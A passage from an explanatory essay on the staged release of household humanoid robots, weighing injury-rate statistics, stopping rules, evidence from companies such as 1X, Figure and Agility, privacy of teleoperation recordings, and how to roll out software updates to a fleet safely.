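Even if the first stage passes with no serious injuries, the true rate could still be one per 3,000 hours. At that rate, the robot would seriously injure about 100 people in the second stage. If the second stage also passes with no serious injuries, the company still couldn't rule out a rate that would lead to 30 in the third. So to justify moving to the next stage, the company needs the measurements and arguments in its safety case as well as a clean record.

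A rule for stopping the robots reduces the danger. If the company pauses every robot after the first serious injury, it limits the harm to that injury and any others that happen before the pause takes effect. Under a stricter rule, it could pause them after a near miss, such as any hard contact with someone's head.

Each stage also removes a protection that was in place when the company collected its earlier evidence. The company can learn very little about toddlers from nine thousand hours with adults. Hours in which an operator steers the robot mostly measure how safe the operator is. If operators control the robots for half of the 3 million hours in the last stage, only 1.5 million hours test the policy, and a clean record shows a rate below two per million hours. The hours without an operator are probably easier too, since owners will ask for help with difficult tasks.

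### Parcels, sheet metal and living rooms

Ambi Robotics started with parcel sorting, where each parcel brings a new combination of size, weight and wrapping. In *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) reports a total of 200,000 hours of data and 100 million parcels, or about 500 parcels an hour. Ambi has shown that paid work can get a robot out of the chicken-and-egg problem in one kind of job. Goldberg, its chief scientist, claims only that the data closes the gap for a "practical subclass of robot skills", and a robot won't learn from parcels how to give someone a cup of tea.

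Figure's pilot at BMW was also limited to one job. The humanoid worked for about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News, and placed a sheet-metal part about every 50 seconds. Barriers were added to keep people away from the robot, and BMW improved the factory's 5G coverage. The pilot is useful evidence that a humanoid can repeat a job for months, but much weaker evidence about safety. Even if nobody got hurt, 1,250 hours would rule out only injury rates above about one in 400 hours, and only with those barriers in place.

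Other factory humanoids have not worked many hours either. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) examines the filings of Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record of any humanoid company. Agility had three robots at its main customer and earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Three robots running non-stop would take 114 years to reach 3 million hours. Agility has commitments for nine facilities and an order for 1,000 robots, which it plans to start shipping in 2027, so it may soon have much more evidence.

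NEO, from the American company 1X, is the most ambitious attempt to start in homes. The robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X says it sold its first year's production of more than 10,000 in five days, to customers who paid a refundable $200 deposit. 1X (2026) says its factory can build 10,000 robots a year and plans to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027.

1X has included precautions in both NEO's design and its release plan. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes a robot with a soft body that weighs 30 kilograms. At first, NEO will do only basic chores by itself, and 1X will block cooking. If NEO doesn't know a task, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. Lights around the robot's ears change colour during the session. 1X uses these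 sessions to train the model, so the next attempt should need less help.

In an early test by a journalist, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person was steering it throughout, so training the policy better might not be enough to make it quick and stable.

If all 10,000 robots worked three hours a day, they would work 3 million hours in 100 days. That would be far better evidence than anything available now, but unsafe robots could hurt many people in that time, so it matters how quickly 1X expands and what would make it stop.

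### What has actually reached homes?

Very few general-purpose robots seem to have reached customers' homes by late 2026. The Spokesman-Review reported in June that the startup Weave had laundry-folding robots in "a few homes". Another startup, Gatsby, had cleaned a home in San Francisco with a humanoid that someone in Mexico was steering. In April, 1X was sending robots from its factory to its own laboratory and to internal home tests, and planned its first customer deliveries for later in the year. SMARTmania's November article still described what the first owners would receive, and said that customers outside the United States would wait until at least 2027. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in real homes, but these were experiments, not deliveries.

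Installation totals can overstate how many humanoids are working. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by his estimate, only a few thousand are working, and that people bought most of the others for entertainment.

With so few robots in homes, a lack of injuries would be weak evidence of safety. Ten laundry robots working three hours a day for a year would log about 11,000 hours. A year without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about one per 3,700 hours.

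In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in a federal court in California, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a person's skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure had weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit doesn't show that the robots are unsafe, but if a robot did damage a steel door, Figure should record it in the safety case as a near miss and let an outside assessor see the record.

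### Who carries the risk?

Staged release can provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because engineers who design a mock kitchen choose its furniture and decide what goes wrong. In a real home, a family might leave a skateboard in front of the fridge, hang wet clothes over the robot's charger or ask it to find a hamster. The company could log such events to estimate how often the robot will meet something new and to check the assumptions in its safety case. Keeping robots out of homes can also lead to injuries, because someone who struggles to bend down might fall while picking up laundry that a robot could have lifted.

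The buyer can agree to these risks, but the buyer's toddler can't, and a visitor may not know that the robot is still learning. A company could exclude homes with children from the early stages and ask every adult in the other homes to agree. That would protect people who haven't agreed, but it would also delay evidence about the people most likely to get hurt. The company could gather some of that evidence with dummies and supervised visits before it allows the robot near children unsupervised.

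The recordings affect the same people. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and let owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. Owners don't have to share data for training, and they decide when an operator can connect. These protections are sensible, but blurring people doesn't hide other private information, such as a letter on the table, and the robot can't clean the rooms it may not enter.

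Promises about recordings also depend on everyone who handles the recordings. In 2022, journalists revealed that workers who labelled images for training had shared private pictures from test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner in online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The testers had agreed to let the manufacturer, iRobot, collect video, but presumably didn't expect strangers to share it.

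A fleet can also repeat one mistake many times. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the type of collision, and the car pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, because any of them could have made the same mistake. The advantage of a fleet is that one software change could correct every car.

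A robot company can limit this danger by sending an update to a few homes first. If an update made the robot seriously injure someone once per 1,000 hours of use, robots running three hours a day in 10,000 homes would injure about 30 people on the first day. In 100 homes, the first injury would come after about three days on average, and the company could stop the update before it reached other homes.

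This works less well for rarer faults. If the update caused one serious injury per 100,000 hours, the first injury in the 100 homes would come after 11 months on average, while the full fleet would have one about every three days. Near misses could reveal some of these faults sooner. But the company can't wait 11 months before releasing every update to the full fleet, because some updates fix faults that are already putting people at risk.
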